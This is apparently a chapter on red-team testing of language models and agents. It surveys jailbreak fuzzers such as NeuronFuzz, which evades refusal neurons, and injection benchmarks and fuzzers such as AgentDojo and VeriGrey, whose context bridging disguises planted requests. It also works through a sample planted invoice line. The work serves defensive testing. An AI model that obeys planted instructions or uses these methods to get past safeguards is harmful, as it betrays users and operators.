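A jailbreak fuzzer needs a judge, and the search can find prompts that exploit its mistakes. A fuzzer for prompt injection can often use simple string matching instead. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) takes its targets from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an account and try to break into other players' accounts. In one kind of attack, message extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal a secret access code. In the other, output hijacking, the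 attacker gets it to print "Access Granted". The oracle only has to look for a fixed string in either case, just as Copperline's tester looks for LANTERN-4471.

In its preparation stage, PromptFuzz applies each of the five mutations to each of 80 human-written seeds and tries the results against 50 practice defences, which takes 20,000 queries for each kind of attack. It then keeps the 50 seeds whose mutants did best, weights each mutation by its success, and saves the 20 best mutants of each type.

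PromptFuzz uses most of its budget in the focus stage, which attacks the real targets. It selects seeds by tree search and favours mutations with higher weights. It also gives the rewriting model three saved mutants that resemble the seed, as examples to follow. If a new prompt fails against too many defences, the fuzzer stops testing it and keeps it out of the pool, even if it broke a few.

Against 150 defences of each kind on GPT-3.5, the best single prompt extracted the code from 64.9% and hijacked the output of 75.3%. A version of GPTFuzzer adapted to the same task reached 35.3% and 52.7%, and the best seeds reached 20.7% and 18.0%. Without early stopping, the hijacking rate fell from 75.3% to 40.7%. The full search cost around $30 for each kind of attack.

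These figures somewhat overstate the fuzzer's performance because it picked its best prompts using the same 150 defences. The competition itself was a fairer test. Yu, Shao and colleagues entered ten of the fuzzer's prompts by hand, without adding any of their own, and after two hours they ranked 7th among over 4,000 accounts, as of 21 May 2024. The leaderboard ranks players by account balance, which they increase by stealing from others. The prompts broke into the accounts in 5th, 6th, 8th and 10th place but none of the top four.

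The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,940 examples, many of them showing the model how to resist injections. The best seed's success rate fell below 5%, but testing with only the old seeds would have overstated the improvement. A new PromptFuzz search against the fine-tuned model still found prompts that worked against more than 10% of the defences, and its prompts together broke more than 40%.

The new prompts were also harder to detect. The team tested the 20 best prompts for each kind of attack on two commercial detection services. At most one of the 20 developed against the original model got past either service, compared with 8 to 18 of the 20 developed against the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may have forced the search towards less obvious wording, though these results come from a single run. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the success rates don't apply to systems in use today,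 but Copperline should still repeat the search after adding a defence, with that defence switched on.

### Spending fewer queries

GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every question. With 200 questions and 4,000 queries, that allows for about 20 templates. Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, found that the templates also tended to break the same easy questions. Their fuzzer keeps GPTFuzzer's loop and changes how it spends the budget:

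- It drops a question from the search once any template has broken it. The team added this change to GPTFuzzer as well, for a fair comparison.
- It gives up on a template after failures on 10% of the questions in a row. With 200 questions, a useless template then costs 20 queries instead of 200. The price is that a template able to break 10% of the questions has a 12% chance of failing on the first 20, so a special mutation that changes nothing lets the fuzzer try such a template again later.
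- It tries the human-written templates before mutating any, which deals with the easy questions.
- It learns which mutations work best for the descendants of each original seed, and which templates are worth mutating.
- It has five more mutations. One adds rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal, and another has the rewriting model work out how an earlier template improved and make the same changes to a new one.

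On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions with 4,000 queries, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer, and needed 20 queries per success instead of 73. Removing its changes one at a time lowered the success rate to 31% without the rule for giving up early, 54% without the new mutations, 76% without the new selection methods, and 93% without the initial pass through the human-written templates. GPTFuzzer reached 69% when allowed five times as many queries, so its poor result on GPT-4o was partly due to a shortage of queries rather than the model's resistance. The results are also dated, since the targets were models from 2023 and 2024.

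The experiment also weakens the case for tree search. Goel and colleagues use a simpler rule, which sometimes picks a template at random and otherwise favours templates with a good record. When they put GPTFuzzer's tree search back, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%. The best selection rule probably depends on the budget and the mutations, so a more elaborate rule isn't necessarily better.

The team also paired 1,171 of the successful prompts with safe replies and fine-tuned Gemma 7B on the pairs. A new search then succeeded on 26% of the questions instead of 100%, and needed 76 queries per success instead of 7. However, the training prompts included the test questions, so the model might do worse on others.

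### Neuron coverage

All these fuzzers judge a prompt by the reply. Software testers had earlier looked for a signal inside the network that could do the job of code coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the units that make up a neural network, and each produces a number for a given input. For a set of tests,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons).

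*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that its tests activate, to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. DeepXplore runs several networks on the same input and alters the input until they disagree, while also trying to activate new neurons. It treats a disagreement as a sign of an error. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, which left room for new tests to increase coverage.

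Later versions of neuron coverage are more detailed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another version counts outputs outside that range.

High coverage doesn't mean thorough testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% neuron coverage, and reports that further tests could still reveal odd behaviour after coverage was complete. The difference from DeepXplore's figures may be due to different thresholds and networks. Dependence on the threshold is itself a weakness, because a tester can raise the score by lowering *t*. Coverage also has only a limited correlation with robustness, according to *There is Limited Correlation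 between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

This research developed around classifiers, many of them for images, but the objection seems at least as strong for chatbots. A poem about toasters may activate neurons that no earlier message did, without bringing an attacker any closer to an undeserved refund. A fuzzer that rewarded messages for activating new neurons would therefore collect harmless messages like this one.

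### NeuronFuzz

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, August 2026) also looks at neurons, but only at those that respond to harmful requests. Its fuzzer searches for templates that make these neurons respond less. It needs only the activations from the model's first pass over the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it can compare two prompts even if the model would refuse both.

The method first builds an alarm score for a particular model:

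1. Collect harmful and harmless requests, and put some of each into the same jailbreak templates. Because the template is the same, any difference in the activations has to come from the request.
2. Train a simple classifier 100 times to separate harmful from harmless inputs, each time on a random 70% of the examples. Keep the neurons that are among the most influential in at least 60 of the 100 runs and consistently point towards "harmful".
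3. Combine the chosen neurons into a score between 0 and 1 by logistic regression, score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*)). Here *z* holds their activations, adjusted to a common scale, and *w* and *b* are learned weights. Plain harmless requests score near 0 and plain harmful ones near 1.

NeuronFuzz then selects a template with GPTFuzzer's tree search. It finds the template's three most sensitive tokens using the alarm score's gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each token changes slightly. A small language model proposes replacements that fit the sentence, and NeuronFuzz scores eight of the new templates. Templates with lower alarm scores get higher rewards. The harmful request stays the same, because otherwise the fuzzer could lower the score by asking for something milder. The target model writes a reply only at the end, to confirm the result.

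Prompts with lower scores do seem to succeed more often. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, ordinary jailbreak prompts that failed had an average score of 0.94, and those that succeeded averaged 0.56. Xu and colleagues also sorted 4,000 prompts into ten groups by score on each of three models, and the groups with lower scores generally had higher success rates. They could not run this check on the two most resistant models, where only 14 and 48 of the 4,000 prompts had succeeded.

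The main comparison used 100 harmful questions, and the table gives the share for which each method found a working prompt. LLM-Fuzzer is the later version of GPTFuzzer, and PAIR has an attacking model revise its own prompts.

| Target, with release date | 64 unmodified templates | PAIR | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 25% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
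| DeepSeek-R1-14B (January 2025) | 18% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B (March 2025) | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) | 0% | 43% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (April 2026) | 4% | 37% | 49% | 76% |

NeuronFuzz needed one reply from the target per success, compared with 16 to 22 for PAIR and 180 to 304 for LLM-Fuzzer. The difference in time was smaller because reading prompts and computing gradients also takes time. NeuronFuzz took 51 to 73 seconds per success, about half as long as LLM-Fuzzer, and building the alarm score added about 18 minutes per model. PAIR was faster than NeuronFuzz on three of the five models, but the averages exclude questions on which a method failed, and PAIR failed on more than half of the questions for GPT-OSS-20B.

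Knowing where to make a change mattered even more than a finer score. With 100 rounds on GPT-OSS-20B, the complete method succeeded on 99% of the questions. When it kept the alarm score but replaced tokens at random positions, it succeeded on 21%. When it also replaced the alarm score with only whether each reply was a success, it succeeded on 4%. The 4% is far below LLM-Fuzzer's 48% on the same model, probably because swapping three tokens is a much weaker mutation than rewriting a whole template, so it is weak evidence of how well fuzzers that rely on replies can do.

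A good classifier also doesn't necessarily guide a search well. When the team chose neurons by a simpler statistical ranking on Llama-3.1-8B, the score separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before, but the search succeeded on 82% of the questions instead of 100%.

Xu and colleagues also propose using the alarm score as a filter. Successful jailbreaks tend to score in the middle of the range, and a filter based on this caught 88% of them on average while wrongly flagging 5% of other inputs. However, the test used ordinary jailbreak templates. An attacker who could compute the score could keep searching until a prompt scored as low as a harmless one.

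### Searching without the weights

NeuronFuzz needs the model's weights, so Copperline can't use it on the model it rents, though the model's developer can. Anyone who runs an open model can also use NeuronFuzz on that model, then send the resulting templates to a closed one. Xu and colleagues searched for templates that worked on both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then sent them unchanged to other models. The table gives the results for recent models, averaged over five runs.

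| Target | Best template | Any of the best five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 85.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 24.6% | 37.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (January 2026) | 70.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) | 63.2% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 53.0% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 66.8% | 95.6% |
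| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 17.2% | 28.6% |

None of these models answered any of the questions without a template, but one template taken from two small open models worked for about a sixth of the questions even on the most resistant targets. The lower rates don't show that those models would resist a search aimed directly at them. The team generally turned reasoning off where it was optional, so the results may not apply to the models as people use them. They tested no Claude models or closed OpenAI models, and sent the prompts to the models alone, without the filters and instructions of an application like Copperline's.

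Another approach uses an open model to decide which words to change and a closed model to test the result. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) observe that a few words in a prompt usually account for most of a model's tendency to refuse it. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, uses the open model's activations to find these words and concentrates its rewriting on them. Limited to 25 queries, it succeeded on 84% of requests on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5, but both models are now old.

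The method depends on different models refusing for similar reasons. As evidence, Chen and colleagues report that refusal scores from different models' activations had rank correlations often approaching 0.90. However, their test set mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so some of the agreement only shows that all the models can tell the two apart. A more convincing result is that the success rate changed by no more than 3% when the team switched to a different open model.

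Keeping the number of queries small matters because providers limit how fast customers can send queries and may suspend an account after repeated jailbreak attempts. Copperline should get its provider's permission before it runs any of these fuzzers, because a suspension could take its own assistant offline.

### Models that write the attacks

PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, use an attacking model to write prompts instead of a fixed list of mutations. PAIR's attacking model revises its prompt based on the target's reply and a judge's verdict. TAP's attacking model explores several lines of attack at once, as branches of a tree, and TAP drops the unpromising ones to save queries. Both methods usually work on one request at a time, while a fuzzer's template can be used with many requests and is easy to store and rerun.

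Goel and colleagues compared their fuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM, with published results for PAIR and TAP. On a GPT-4 Turbo model from 2023, PAIR succeeded on 39% of the questions, one version of TAP on 42% and another on 82%, and TurboFuzzLLM on 97%. The budgets weren't matched, so this is weak evidence that fuzzing is the better method. In the more recent tests by Xu and colleagues, PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer had similar success rates on most models, but PAIR needed far fewer replies.

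Instead of prompting an attacking model, a tester can train one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the target gives a harmful reply. The trained model usually finds one successful attack and repeats it. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) avoid this by training the model with the aim of producing each output with probability proportional to its reward. If one attack earns 0.8 and another earns 0.4, the model should produce the first twice as often as the second.

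Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, built on earlier work by Lee and colleagues to train a small attacker model, Qwen3-1.7B, against Gemma3-4B. They counted a prompt as successful if five replies to it had an average toxicity score above 0.5. After initial fine-tuning on example attacks, 8% of the attacker's prompts succeeded. This rose to 79% after GFlowNet training and a final round of training on the attacker's own most successful prompts. The prompts also became more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54.

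The 79% isn't comparable with the fuzzers' results because this attacker writes the request as well as the wording around it, so it can succeed by asking for things that the target refuses less often. Ozcam and colleagues also don't compare their attacker with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from GFlowNets.

### Does fuzzing work on language models?

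In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, Sauter, writing for the testing-tool company Promptfoo, calls fuzzing "rarely successful" for applications built on language models. Fuzzing here means sending a fixed list of payloads, as security testers do with websites. Every application has its own purpose and instructions, so a list of 10,000 payloads may fail entirely. For example, a hotel-booking assistant that answers only questions about trips will probably reject a bare request for bomb-making instructions. The same request is more likely to work inside a message about finding a hotel in Miami for under $500. Sauter recommends generating attacks for each application, which is what Promptfoo's product does, but gives no measurements.

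Tests by Xu and colleagues support the complaint about fixed lists. Their 64 unmodified templates succeeded on none of the 100 questions with GPT-OSS-20B and on 4% with Gemma-4-E4B. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates such templates and keeps the ones that work, succeeded on 48% and 49% respectively. The complaint therefore doesn't apply to fuzzers that learn from the target's replies. AFL doesn't fit Sauter's definition either, because it has never relied on a fixed list of inputs.

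Tailoring the seeds matters more, because a search needs some early successes to build on. If Copperline's assistant rejects every message that isn't about appliances, a pool of general-purpose jailbreaks may never produce one. Mutation can sometimes make up for poor seeds. In the PromptFuzz experiments, every human-written seed failed against 38 of the defences against extraction and 30 of those against hijacking. The fuzzer still broke 68% of the first group and 97% of the second, though its best single prompt worked on only about a quarter. Starting with better seeds is more efficient. Copperline's tester could write thirty messages about late deliveries and faulty toasters, each with a request for the marker or an undeserved refund, and let the fuzzer mutate those.

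Sauter also points out that some attacks need a series of messages. GPTFuzzer's developers rewrote multi-message attacks as single messages so that each test would take one query, and TurboFuzzLLM also sends single messages. These fuzzers would miss an attack in which a customer chats pleasantly about kettles for ten messages before bringing up the refund. A fuzzer could mutate the whole conversation instead, but each test would then take eleven queries, and the fuzzer would have to work out which of the eleven messages had changed the result.

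## How are agents tested for hidden instructions?

To test an agent for indirect prompt injection, testers plant an instruction where an outsider could put one, such as in an invoice or a review. They then run the agent on an ordinary request and check what it did with its tools. Unlike a customer who types an attack into Copperline's chat and can read the reply and try again, someone who hides an instruction this way rarely sees the reply and usually wants the agent to take some action.

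### An invoice with an extra line

Rosa Lindqvist has paid a local repairer to fix her Copperline kettle. She uploads the repairer's invoice and asks what the repair cost and whether the kettle is still under guarantee. The tester has added a line of small print to the invoice, which asks the assistant to save a draft email containing LANTERN-4471. The test has four parts:

- The user task is Rosa's question, which has a known right answer.
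- The injection task is what the planted line asks for, a draft containing the marker.
- The payload's position is the small print under the total.
- The check compares the drafts folder before and after the run. The test fails if a new draft contains the marker.

The assistant runs on a test copy of the shop's systems, which records a trace, an ordered log of tool calls with their arguments and results:

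| Step | Logged event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Copperline's code extracts the invoice text | Repair cost of £18, plus the planted line |
| 2 | The assistant looks up the order | Kettle bought on 4 March 2025, two-year guarantee |
| 3 | The assistant saves a draft email | New draft with the text LANTERN-4471 |
| 4 | The assistant replies to Rosa | The repair cost £18 and the guarantee runs until 4 March 2027 |

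The reply is correct and polite, and it does not contain the marker. A person or a judge who read only the reply would pass this run, but the run fails the check on the drafts folder.

The absence of a malicious draft in the drafts folder doesn't prove that the agent resisted the hidden instructions. The PDF reader may have dropped the small print, so the model never saw them. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) therefore records exposure, meaning whether the planted text appeared in the tool messages shown to the model, separately from what the agent did. The agent may also have saved the draft and then deleted it. One of the standard injection tasks asks the agent to email a security code to the attacker and then delete the sent message, so a tester should search the trace as well as the final state.

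### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test bed built from cases like Rosa's. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools, invented data and placeholders for payloads. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, and each pair is a security case.

| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases | Example of an injection task |
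| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

The test bed has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026), with all the added cases in Workspace. Because the test bed changes, a result needs a version number to be comparable with others.

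Each AgentDojo task comes with a short function that inspects the simulated mailbox, bank account or calendar and returns pass or fail. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also list the tool calls that solve each user task, and AgentDojo uses this list to put payloads only in results that the agent should read. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each injection task alone, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it for an attacker isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

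AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any adversarial side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Rosa's run would fail the second score because of the stray draft, even though her answer was right. *SecOPD* instead describes the scores as overlapping, so one run can count as both useful and successfully attacked.

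A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the other scores. In the 2024 tests, Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in only 1% of cases, but it solved just 25% of the user tasks without an attack, so it may have lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o solved similar shares of the user tasks without an attack (67% and 69%), but attacks succeeded in 11% of cases against Claude 3 Opus and 48% against GPT-4o.

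An attack can also fail because the agent does nothing. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt, but the traces showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers changed the prompt to tell the agent it had enough information to act. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which CaMeL, a defence that enforces security policies on an agent's actions, scored zero on another benchmark for both attack success and both kinds of usefulness.

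The checks can miss partial successes. *Render Before Reading* points out that AgentDojo counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack, though the victim has still lost the money. One Travel task asks the agent to book a hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the attack scored 0%, but it often did one.

The payload's wording greatly affected its success rate. On GPT-4o, a message disguised as an important note from the user succeeded in 48% of cases, while three other standard wordings succeeded in 4% to 6%. Addressing the note to the wrong user or the wrong model cut its success rate by about half. The models are old, but a tester who tries only one wording today could still conclude that an agent is resistant when the payload was just badly written. Later fuzzers search for better wordings.

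### AgentVigil

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) adapts GPTFuzzer's loop to agents. Its black-box fuzzer plants a template in the test bed, runs the agent, and receives only a success-or-failure result. An attacker could get the same information by checking whether a stolen code had arrived in their inbox. A language model rewrites templates using GPTFuzzer's five mutations, and a form of tree search picks which template to rewrite next.

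Most early attempts fail, so success rate alone gives the search little guidance. To address this, Wang and colleagues start with a better collection of templates and score each one by its success rate plus a bonus for every case where no earlier template had succeeded. The bonus helps the search keep templates that rarely work but succeed where others fail.

The search used 142 AgentDojo cases, and another 173 were held back for testing. It ran for ten rounds against an agent using o3-mini, with three new templates per round, each tried on a sample of the search cases. On the search cases, AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time, the starting collection 63%, and the templates after fuzzing 71%. The starting collection, which people supplied, therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points of improvement. On the test cases, the five best templates together reached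 65%, against 34% for the handwritten attacks.

The ablations also suggest that the starting collection matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, the search stopped improving after about four rounds. When they replaced the scoring and tree search with random selection, the search improved much more slowly.

The templates didn't transfer well to every model. On the held-back cases, they succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 28% for the handwritten attacks. The handwritten attacks did better on GPT-4o (25% compared with 19%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8% compared with 4%).

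AgentVigil also attacked web agents in VWA-adv, a benchmark based on realistic websites. Its attacks succeeded 70% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 36% for the benchmark's own attacks. In a more realistic test, the team ran a local copy of an online shop and posted a malicious review from an ordinary customer account. A user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who praised its fingerprint resistance. The agent read the malicious review and went to a web address the attacker had chosen.

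### VeriGrey

AgentVigil treats all failed attacks alike, but some come closer to success than others. A planted line that gets Copperline's assistant to open the drafts folder without saving anything is more promising than one it ignores, even if its replies to Rosa are identical and only the tool calls differ.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, use these differences in a grey-box fuzzer, much as AFL uses code coverage. Their method works in six steps:

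1. Wrap every tool in a few lines of code that log its name and arguments before running it as usual.
2. Write a starting payload for each injection task using a fixed template. Run the agent with each payload and store the sequence of tool calls.
3. Pick a payload and decide how many variants to make. It gets one for calling a new tool, one for a new transition between tools, and one for a new overall sequence.
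4. Have a language model write each variant. The model receives the user's task, the attacker's goal, the old payload and the tool calls that the payload caused.
5. Run the agent with the variant. If the injection task succeeds, save the result as a vulnerability. If it fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, keep the variant for further mutation.
6. Stop when every injection task has succeeded or the agent has run 100 times.

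In step 4, VeriGrey uses what Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. The rewriting model makes the injected request look like part of the user's task by inventing a reason why the task can't be finished without it. For example, it might rewrite the planted line on Rosa's invoice to claim that the guarantee check is valid only once a draft contains the reference LANTERN-4471.

VeriGrey logs the arguments of tool calls. If arguments also count when deciding whether a sequence is new, a search for "kettle" and one for "kettles" are treated as different behaviour. A tester at Copperline could log the arguments but compare only the tool names, so that trivial changes don't fill the pool.

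The team ran one campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 injection tasks per campaign. They measured the share of injection tasks that succeeded at least once, a more lenient measure than AgentDojo's success rate for a single attack. VeriGrey reached 70.7% on GPT-4.1, compared with 37.7% for the black-box baseline. It reached 47.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36.8%, and 81.7% on Qwen3 235B, compared with 67.6%.

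This baseline is a simpler tool that Zhang and colleagues based on AgentVigil, whose code wasn't public. It keeps every mutant and changes each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring, tree search or collection of starting templates. VeriGrey beat this plain black-box search, but AgentVigil itself might have done better.

Context bridging contributed more than tool-call feedback. Success on GPT-4.1 fell from 70.7% to 44.0% without context bridging, and to 59.6% without the feedback. The feedback mattered most for hard injection tasks, which need more steps. Without it, success on these tasks fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

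Zhang and colleagues also tested four defences on about a third of the user tasks, with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | User tasks solved without an attack | Injection tasks achieved by the baseline | Injection tasks achieved by VeriGrey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Put markers around tool results and tell the model to ignore instructions inside them | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
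| Stop the run if a classifier detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Choose the permitted tools before the agent reads any outside text | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the user's request worked well against the baseline but did little to stop VeriGrey, probably because the reminder also reinforces a payload disguised as part of the user's task. The classifier stopped more attacks, but it also stopped so many legitimate runs that the agent solved only half its tasks. Limiting the tools in advance worked best overall, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Rosa's invoice would become such a case if she also asked the assistant to draft an email to the repairer.

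### Coding agents and third-party tools

Zhang and colleagues then tried VeriGrey on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The user asks the agent to fix a bug and run a security scan. The scanner is on a third-party server that the attacker controls. The server connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of adding tools, and returns the payload instead of the scan results.

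The team wrote ten injection tasks, such as sending a secret file to a web address, and allowed an average of ten runs for each. VeriGrey completed nine tasks and the baseline six. On the five hard tasks, which involved changes or files outside the project folder, VeriGrey completed four and the baseline one. Many of Gemini CLI's file tools can't work outside the project folder, but its command-line tool can, and VeriGrey's payloads led the agent to use it. The agent ran in a disposable container with every action approved in advance, so the results don't apply to a user who checks each command before approving it.

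When a defence limited the agent's tools in advance, VeriGrey succeeded at five tasks and the baseline at three. The baseline succeeded at one hard task only when this defence was on, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect on the results of single campaigns.

The last case study used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users can extend with shared "skills", each a script with written instructions. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills that security scanners had flagged as malicious or suspicious. Unmodified, only one of the ten made OpenClaw misbehave, whichever of three models it used. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each, and the number that worked rose to ten with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. In one skill, VeriGrey presented the installation of a malicious package as an ordinary set-up step. The experiment had no black-box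 baseline, so the gain may come from rewriting in general rather than from tool-call feedback.

### ChainFuzzer

VeriGrey starts with a list of things an attacker might want. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the tools' source code and looks for dangerous operations that outside text could reach. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's machine.

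ChainFuzzer finds and confirms such chains in four steps:

1. Find the dangerous operations, called sinks. These run a command or a piece of code, fetch a web address, query a database or fill in a template. A tool counts only if its inputs can affect what the operation receives, so a tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't.
2. Work backwards to find tools that could feed the sink. One tool's output may fit another's input, or one tool may save a file that another later reads. A language model discards combinations that no sensible task would need.
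3. Write a request that makes the agent follow the chain. ChainFuzzer runs the agent, compares the trace with the intended chain, and repairs the request where they diverge, for example by adding a step that creates a missing file. It accepts the request after five successful runs in a row.
4. Insert a test payload, either in the user's message or in outside content that the agent reads, and check the sink. If the model blocks the payload, ChainFuzzer changes its form and tries again.

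Wu and colleagues applied this to 20 popular open-source agent applications and frameworks with 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They found 2,388 candidate chains, wrote working requests for 2,213, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool. The work took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 121 million tokens, or about 330,000 tokens per vulnerability.

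Only 140 of the 365 involved a payload in outside content. The other 225 required a malicious user, so they matter most for an agent that runs on a company's servers and takes requests from strangers. Even the 140 depended on a request that ChainFuzzer had repaired until the agent followed the chain, and ordinary users might not make such a request. For command execution, the check requires only that the payload influence the command, so an agent built to run its user's commands could fail while working as intended.

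Wu and colleagues compare ChainFuzzer only with reduced versions of itself. It found 63 vulnerabilities without searching for chains, 96 without repairing requests, and 132 without changing blocked payloads. The first result is almost true by definition, because 63 is also the number of vulnerabilities that involve a single tool. The evidence for the repair step is stronger. On a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs before the repairs and 95% afterwards.

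The trace in each finding shows the developer where to intervene. Wu and colleagues recommend restricting what a sink accepts, for example by allowing requests only to approved hosts. They also recommend labelling data by origin so that code can reject a command built from a web page. Copperline could similarly check any amount from an uploaded invoice against the order before it reaches the refund tool.

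### Distance from real use

AgentDojo's tools are Python functions that read and change a small set of invented data. This makes tests cheap (about $35 for all 629 cases on GPT-4o) and repeatable, but it leaves out the thousands of messages in a real mailbox and the logins, pop-ups and slow pages of a real website. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a newer benchmark with simulated office, software-operations and marketplace settings, explicitly makes no claim about web or computer-use agents.

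The tasks are also short and mostly clear. AgentDojo's user tasks need at most 18 tool calls, and each starts with an empty history, so the benchmark can't test a payload that tells the agent to wait for a later request. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reviews five benchmarks, all of which use direct tasks and attack templates that aren't tailored to the task. Real users also make vague requests such as "deal with this email", which require the agent to follow instructions in the email. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would score well on AgentDojo but couldn't carry out such a request.

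AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, is meant to fill this gap with longer tasks, changing plans and helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). It has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. According to *AutoDojo*, only 18 of the 60 requests fully specify what the agent should do.

A tester can place a payload more easily than an attacker can. AgentDojo puts payloads in tool results that the agent should read, and those near the end of a result worked best, with success rates of up to 70% on GPT-4o. A repairer can choose where to put a line on an invoice, but a reviewer can't choose where Copperline's code puts the review in the prompt, or make the retrieval system select it. A tester should measure separately how often the system retrieves the payload and how often the assistant then obeys it. If the system retrieves a planted review for 5% of toaster questions and the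 assistant obeys it 20% of the time, the attack works for 1% of those questions.

Context bridging also gives the tester an advantage, because VeriGrey's rewriting model knows the user's task. Someone who sends an invoice can guess that the user will ask about the cost, but a web page's author may not know why an agent is reading it. *Beyond Instruction Override* assumes a weaker attacker, who plants text once without knowing the task or the system prompt. Its attacks also alter or add calls to tools that the task needs, for example by changing the recipient of a payment the user wanted to make. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, and a trace of tool names would look normal, so the check has to examine each call's arguments.

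### Developers' own results

Model developers test agents in settings closer to real products, with browsers, coding tools and whole desktops. Anthropic divides its injection tests into tool use, coding, computer use (where the agent operates a desktop) and browser use. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to injection in the last three. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures behind this claim. VentureBeat covers the cards for earlier models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August update.

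| Model and type of agent | Attack success rate | Basis | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards | Attacks that the model encountered | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, computer use with extended thinking | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | Without safeguards; 57.1% by the 200th with them | VentureBeat |
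| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | Each attempt, before safeguards, in 129 environments | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5, browser | 0% | 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
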